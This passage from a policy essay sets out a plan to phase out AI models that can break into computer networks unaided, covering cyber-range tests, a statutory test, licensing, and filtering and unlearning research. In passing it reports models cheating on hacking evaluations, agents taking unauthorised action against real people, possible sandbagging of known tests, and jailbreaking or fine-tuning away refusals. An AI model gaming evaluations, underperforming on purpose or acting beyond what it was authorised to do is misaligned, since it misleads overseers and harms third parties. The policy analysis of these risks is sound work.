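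Announcing the date years ahead also encourages companies to publish their best models in 2029, and those copies would remain legal permanently. After that, people who wanted an open model would keep using and improving the old ones. Plan A therefore cannot remove any dangerous ability that open models acquire before 2030.

Most open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so the ban depends heavily on the Chinese government. Alexander expects that an American ban on companies serving Chinese models would not be very effective, but that a Chinese ban on producing them would be. That is plausible because training a leading model takes a large data centre and a lot of money, both of which a government can detect.

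### The case for keeping models open

Defenders of open models object that a ban would give a few companies and governments control over a technology everyone else depends on. The American order that took Fable 5 offline strengthened this argument. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer keep open-weight models as a hedge against another such order. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models, so most other countries cannot build equivalent models themselves. A copy on a hospital's own servers will keep working whatever either government decides.

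The same independence protects against censorship. A company that hosts its model can make it avoid a political subject for every user overnight, but it cannot change copies that people have downloaded. Outsiders can even undo censorship already in a model, as Perplexity did with its version of R1, which was trained under Chinese law.

Researchers also need the weights to examine how a model works internally, to test whether its safeguards can be removed, and to repeat each other's experiments on a model that does not change. Small companies can adapt an open model without paying a competitor for each request. Plan A would let them keep the old models, but these would fall further behind newer ones each year.

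Others question how much harm an open release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should compare what an open model lets people do with what they could already do using search engines and other tools. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended monitoring them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing patches, which organisations can fix themselves. But an AI system can try those weaknesses on far more targets than human hackers could.

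Plan A tries to address the concern about power by requiring companies to publish their research, so that any company with enough computing power could train a comparable model. It predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Customers would have a choice of providers, but a university or hospital still couldn't train or keep its own model. Alexander himself is less optimistic than the plan. He worries that a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, and that the United States could pressure foreign companies into blocking American users.

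The concern about power is the strongest objection, and open algorithms only partly address it. But defenders have no good way to correct a mistaken release, so testing before publication matters more for open models than for hosted ones. A rule that barred only models with a specified dangerous ability would preserve most of the benefits of openness, if regulators could measure that ability reliably.

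### Four months behind

Current estimates put open models about four months behind closed ones overall in 2026. If a government withdrew a hosted model on its release day, people could therefore expect a freely downloadable equivalent about four months later. If it gave customers six months to switch, the equivalent would arrive before the withdrawal was complete.

The average conceals large differences between abilities, and open models seem to be further behind in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests of Kimi K3 that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published in July 2026:

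| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model exploited to run its own code | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities. Ordinary customers would have got less help from the closed models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

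In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company, although a full attempt cost only about £65. Less than four months later, Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download, completed a comparable attack in one out of ten attempts. The two tests may have used different networks, and Kimi K3's was weakly defended. The result is still a warning, because an attacker who can afford ten attempts needs only one to succeed.

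Alexander, writing in mid-2026, expected open models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within six to twelve months, or some time in 2027. The average gap of four months would have put this around October 2026. The test results make his estimate more believable for hacking. A withdrawal could lengthen the gap by ending distillation, but it would not stop other developers from finding the same methods on their own.

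### Websites, cloud companies and hardware

Regulators can still make a model harder to find and run after its weights are public. The easiest first step is to require hosting sites to remove known copies, which would keep a banned model out of search results and stop ordinary software from downloading it automatically. This would not affect private file-sharing, and the Runway and Civitai cases suggest that officials would have to keep looking for reposted versions.

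Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers. A government can order these companies to stop offering a model. Cloud companies that rent out chips are harder to enlist. They know who their customers are and how many chips each one uses, but they might have to inspect a customer's private files to find out which model the customer is running. Requiring them to check customers who rent many chips, and to investigate credible complaints, would be less intrusive than searching every machine.

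Hardware is a real obstacle to running the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common level. To run at full speed, the model has to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone require 18 chips, which would cost about $560,000 at the price Scher and colleagues use. Renting would be much cheaper. Three servers with eight chips each would cost $72 an hour, assuming $3 per chip per hour.

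MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would not quite prevent this, because it counts computing speed but not memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. A dozen H200s could hold Kimi K3 and stay within the limit. A treaty meant to stop people from running large models would therefore have to limit memory as well as speed.

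Even then, the obstacle would shrink as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that continues, restrictions on large chips would delay a home user by about a year. They would not affect image generators, which already run on gaming cards and are the only models Britain has legislated against possessing.

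## A phase-out plan for one AI capability

Suppose a legislature wanted to phase out AI models' ability to break into a computer network in multiple steps without human help. No government has proposed this, so the thresholds and dates here are illustrative. Two OpenAI models already have this ability, at least against a test network with no security staff, and British officials expect comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download, to appear during 2027. A government could withdraw the hosted models within months, but it could do little about an open-weight model after publication. Any gains would be temporary unless the law also restricted what companies train next.

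### Defining a break-in

"Hacking ability" is too vague for a statute, so legislators need a task that testers can watch a model complete or fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has built several such tasks. It calls them cyber ranges, and in each one a model attacks a simulated company network on its own.

In a test range called The Last Ones, a model starts without login details on a network of about 20 machines. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model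 to finish it. But AISI had planted weaknesses in the network, and nobody was defending it.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. The model has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password from the research section of a fictional company. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, and AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number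 of runs:

| Model and release | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible,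 and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

OpenAI has its own definition in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model at this level, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, and OpenAI now puts GPT-6.2 Astra there too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, supports that model's classification. It reports that the model exploited several unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

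The Critical level describes the danger better than any single test network does, but OpenAI decides which models meet it. A company that stood to lose a product would have good reason to decide differently. The plan therefore uses a government test:

*A model is covered if, with its safeguards off and with only a goal and a network connection, it takes control of a hardened network with no planted route at least once in 60 attempts. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.*

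Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The number of attempts matters because attackers can keep trying. If a model fails all n attempts, and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures in ten attempts, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, but after sixty straight failures it is at most about 5%. Sixty attempts that each used the whole budget would cost roughly $14,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's per-token price in AISI's test, so a government could easily afford to test every leading model this way.

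The choice of network matters more. If The Last Ones were the standard, the law would cover Kimi K3, which completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and which people have been downloading since July. A ban would then begin with copies that nobody can recall. The harder standard avoids that problem, but it would not stop today's attackers from using open models, because it targets a stronger kind of attack that is not yet common. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers exploited known flaws, using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to other models.

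### Two problems with the test

Testers may underestimate a model, and a regulator that clears one version may be wrong about the next within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model, which AISI received later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower three times, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

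A model also scores higher when it has more tokens to use and better software tools around it. AISI found that models were still improving when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The law should therefore let testers use the best tools available and require a new test whenever the developer changes the weights.

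Developers might also train a model to do badly on a known test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Officials would need to keep the test networks secret and change them often.

A high score can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five leading models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs on AISI's hacking tasks. Testers would have to read the record of each successful run before counting it.

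The other problem is that the same skills have lawful uses. To solve Zero Energy, the models studied how machines exchange data, worked out how Windows behaves internally and repaired their own tools, all of which programmers do at work. Defenders also need to find flaws before attackers do. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The NCSC wants defenders to use AI agents to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*.

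Defining the capability as a complete break-in helps, because a model that only finds flaws in code would not meet the definition. But a model that is very useful to defenders will often be able to complete a break-in too. No test can separate defensive use from offensive use, so the plan needs an exemption for defenders.

### The design choices

For hosted models, the plan covers the weights and every checkpoint, backup and altered version. A ban on a product name would be easy to avoid because the same weights can be offered under more than one name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

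The cut-off date is the day of the announcement, to avoid a rush like the one for handguns when Canada's government gave five months' notice. A legislature usually cannot punish a company for releasing a model before the law existed, but it can forbid the company to keep offering a model released after the announcement, much as Britain's 2022 order covered Huawei equipment bought after 2020.

Developers, cloud companies and any business that holds its own copy of the model have to register. Ordinary users do not, since they have nothing to surrender. The American machine-gun register worked partly because it existed long before Congress closed it, so officials should start registering powerful models before they know which ones they will ban.

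Existing holders may keep a covered model during the transition if they store it securely, accept inspections and do not transfer it. Transfers kept most American machine guns in circulation for decades. Providers also have to block ordinary customers from using the model to attack networks, but those customers can still use it for other work.

Defenders can apply for a licence, as New Zealand's pest controllers could for banned guns. Each licence would name the organisation, last a year, and allow attacks only on systems that the holder owns or has permission to test. The regulator would have to watch for licence holders who resell access. As long as defenders use a covered model, its weights have to exist somewhere, so the exemption would change the plan's purpose from eliminating the weights to putting them in safer hands.

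Ordinary customers have six months to make the transition, the same period President Trump gave some federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A longer period would be easier for customers, but an early deadline removes more danger than a late one with slightly better compliance, as the calculations for guns and transformers showed.

The plan pays developers nothing, because they can sell a replacement and compensation would reward them for building the next covered model. It pays part of the cost of switching for small hospitals and local authorities, since their position is closer to that of the rural American carriers whose new equipment Congress funded.

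At the end of the phase-out, developers must delete the weights or permanently remove the capability. A single copy may remain in a secure facility for licensed defenders. That copy needs an end date, even if the regulator can extend it. The United States set no end date for PCB transformers, and the number registered has fallen very slowly.

| Choice | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Chips |
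|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weights, with all checkpoints, backups and altered versions | Each published model and its altered versions | A group of chips able to run a covered model |
| Cut-off date | Day of announcement | Same day, for publishing weights | Same day, for unregistered sales |
| Who registers | Developers, cloud companies, businesses with copies | Hosting sites and companies that run the model for others | Chip makers, dealers and data centres |
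| Conditions for existing holders | Secure storage, inspections, attack-blocking safeguards, no transfers | No supply to others | Inspections, no unlicensed use of covered models |
| Defenders | One-year licences for named organisations | Licensed copies for testing | Licensed data centres |
| Transition | Six months | 30 days for hosting sites and providers | 12 months to register |
| Payment | None to developers, help for small essential services | None | Only for small collections that owners give up |
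| Final duty | Delete the weights or remove the capability | Take the files down, no searches of homes | Keep the chips under monitoring |

The open-weight column requires much less of owners because neither payment nor searches would work for files that anyone can copy. The chip column supports the other two but would be the most expensive to enforce. A dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold a model as large as Kimi K3, so a rule strict enough to stop small groups from running covered models would also apply to many universities and small companies.

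### A schedule for hosted models

The dates below assume the legislature passes the law in six weeks. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within four weeks of the Christchurch attack, but AI companies would probably oppose a ban more strongly, both in court and politically.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The government announces the plan, and the cut-off date takes effect |
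| 15 March 2027 | The law comes into force, covering any model released since 1 February |
| 22 March 2027 | Developers and cloud companies report every copy they hold |
| 1 April 2027 | Providers block network attacks for everyone except licensed defenders |
| 1 May 2027 | The regulator publishes a list of replacement models that have passed the test |
| 1 August 2027 | Ordinary customers lose access |
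| 1 October 2027 | Extensions for hospitals and other essential services end |
| 1 November 2027 | Developers delete or disable all copies except the defenders' copy |
| 1 November 2028 | Defenders' access ends unless the regulator renews it |

Open models could gain this capability before the schedule ends. AISI's list of publications gives the gap in hacking ability between leading open and closed models as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a comparable open model could appear between January and April 2027. Haigh cites a lag of four to six months and says open models will probably reach Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027. If someone publishes one in March, attackers will have an alternative without safeguards five months before sales of the hosted models to ordinary customers end in August. The ban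 on publishing weights is therefore more urgent than the withdrawal of the hosted models, and like Plan A's ban, it depends mainly on China.

Existing institutions could each handle part of a phase-out. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models, but they rely on developers' cooperation and cannot order a withdrawal. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in one evening under export law, but whether that law covers hosted models is still in dispute. Congress would do better to pass a new statute that names a regulator and gives companies a quick appeal. Keeping the testers separate from the regulator would also help, since developers will share more with people who cannot fine them.

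To check that developers had deleted every copy, the regulator would need inspections, company records and rewards for whistleblowers, and might still miss one.

### Removing the capability and keeping the model

New Zealand let owners keep a banned gun if a gunsmith permanently altered it. Similarly, removing an AI model's ability to break into networks would save customers from switching models, because they could still use it to write software or answer questions. Developers can try to remove the ability in three main ways.

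The first method is to add safeguards. It is the least permanent because it leaves the capability in place. AISI's list of publications includes a technique from February 2026 that automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A provider that hosts its model can respond with better filters, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

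In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make one. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on hacking puzzles. It was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year. The extra training removed the safeguards but did not give the model abilities far beyond those it already had. That is reassuring if the model is weak, but a model that can already solve Zero Energy could be dangerous once its safeguards are removed.

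Filtering works earlier, by removing dangerous material from the text a model learns from. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested it in 2025 on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

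The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing protections after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt, so an attacker who had the right documents might not need to retrain the model. AISI was more cautious in October 2026, after testing filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

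Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model by adjusting its weights. Early versions mostly hid the knowledge. In 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested eight methods for removing knowledge of dangerous biology and undid even the best of them within 16 steps of further training. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and training a large model normally takes many thousands.

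More thorough unlearning is harder to reverse. Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) first made a model unlearn something, then added random noise to a copy and trained the copy to imitate the altered model. In small experiments with languages and arithmetic, the removed ability was as hard to restore as if the model had never seen the material. The method took 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) arranged training so that knowledge of biology collected in particular weights, which they then deleted. Restoring it took seven times as much further training as after a standard unlearning method. However, their models were tiny by current standards, and standard unlearning can be reversed in so few steps that restoring the knowledge may still take little training.

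None of these experiments removed the ability to break into a network, which looks harder to isolate. A filter can recognise a document about a dangerous virus, but the knowledge behind a break-in is spread across manuals, programming forums and cryptography textbooks. Models also gain much of the skill by practising long tasks. A developer that removed all of this text and practice would probably end up with a model that was much worse at programming.

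For hosted models, the plan could accept imperfect removal, because customers do not have the weights and so cannot retrain them. The regulator would repeat the 60 attempts on the altered model with its other safeguards turned off. For open-weight models, testers should also try to restore the capability through further training, on a budget a criminal group could plausibly afford. On present evidence, few developers could pass that test without also making their model worse at ordinary programming.

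### Preparing the people who depend on the model

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra will have been available for almost eleven months by the scheduled withdrawal date, and some customers will have rebuilt their work around it.

Customers need to know where they use the model before they can replace it. A hospital may use it through its own software, a supplier's booking system and a contractor's help desk, but only the first will appear in the hospital's records. The law should require suppliers to tell customers within a month which of their products use the model. Customers then need a replacement they can test alongside the old model, with their own documents and instructions, because two models with similar benchmark scores may handle the same patient letter differently.

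Some users will have lost the ability to work without AI. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) proposes a checklist for organisations that withdraw an AI system, to establish whether staff could still do the task competently without it and whether office procedures assume its answers will be available. An organisation that finds a gap can retrain people while the model is still running. Frimpong also recommends keeping a record of the system's decisions and naming someone to deal with the consequences.

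His best example is a Dutch system that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. By 2021, well after the system had stopped, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The parallel with a dangerous but useful model is limited, because the Dutch system was withdrawn for treating people unfairly. But a council that used a covered model to assess benefit claims may also face challenges to those assessments after the weights are gone. It will need the stored inputs and answers, because nobody can run the model again.

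Frimpong doubts that organisations will follow such a checklist voluntarily, because it asks them to document their own failures. He suggests making the checklist a condition of contracts or licences and protecting those who report problems honestly. In the phase-out plan, the regulator could grant an extension until October only to essential services that had completed the checklist. Extensions would then go to organisations that had tried to switch, and the regulator would learn which replacements were failing.

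### The next model

Phasing out existing models achieves little if a new model has the same capability. A sales ban on guns or electrical transformers can stop manufacturers from making more of the same thing, but AI developers often produce a dangerous ability while trying to build something else. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run, and its successor did so in November for less than half the cost. A law that covered only models existing on 1 February 2027 could be obsolete before ordinary customers lost access to them in August.

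The plan must therefore apply to training as well as to existing units. Developers would need a licence for any training run large enough to produce a covered model. They would test the model at set points during training, using the same 60 attempts, and stop if it succeeded. They could continue only after removing the capability or moving the weights into a facility approved for defenders' use. Because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed, the regulator would have to lower the licensing threshold regularly, and more companies would need a licence each year.

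The rule also has to cover testing, since a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. A developer testing for a banned capability should also have to run its tests offline.

Developers have a strong reply that they may be unable to improve a model's general programming without also improving its ability to break into networks. Estimates of how quickly models are improving give this some support. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Data from the research group METR implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. These similar rates could have separate causes, but the Astra models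 used largely the same tools and reasoning against Zero Energy that a good engineer uses.

If the developers are right, the legislature can either stop companies from training models that are better at programming, or let them train such models and restrict who may use them. The first option would be almost as burdensome as MIRI's treaty, but would control only one capability. The second is far more likely to pass and would still keep the strongest hosted models away from most criminals. But each developer would hold weights worth stealing, and the ban on publishing them would have to work everywhere.

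Without international agreement, the plan can therefore only delay the capability's general use. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he hopes for a global agreement on AI and will put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Without China, the plan might keep the capability out of general use for a few months after a closed model first acquires it. Those months would be useful if organisations followed the NCSC's advice to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch exposed ones within hours and replace those they can no longer patch.
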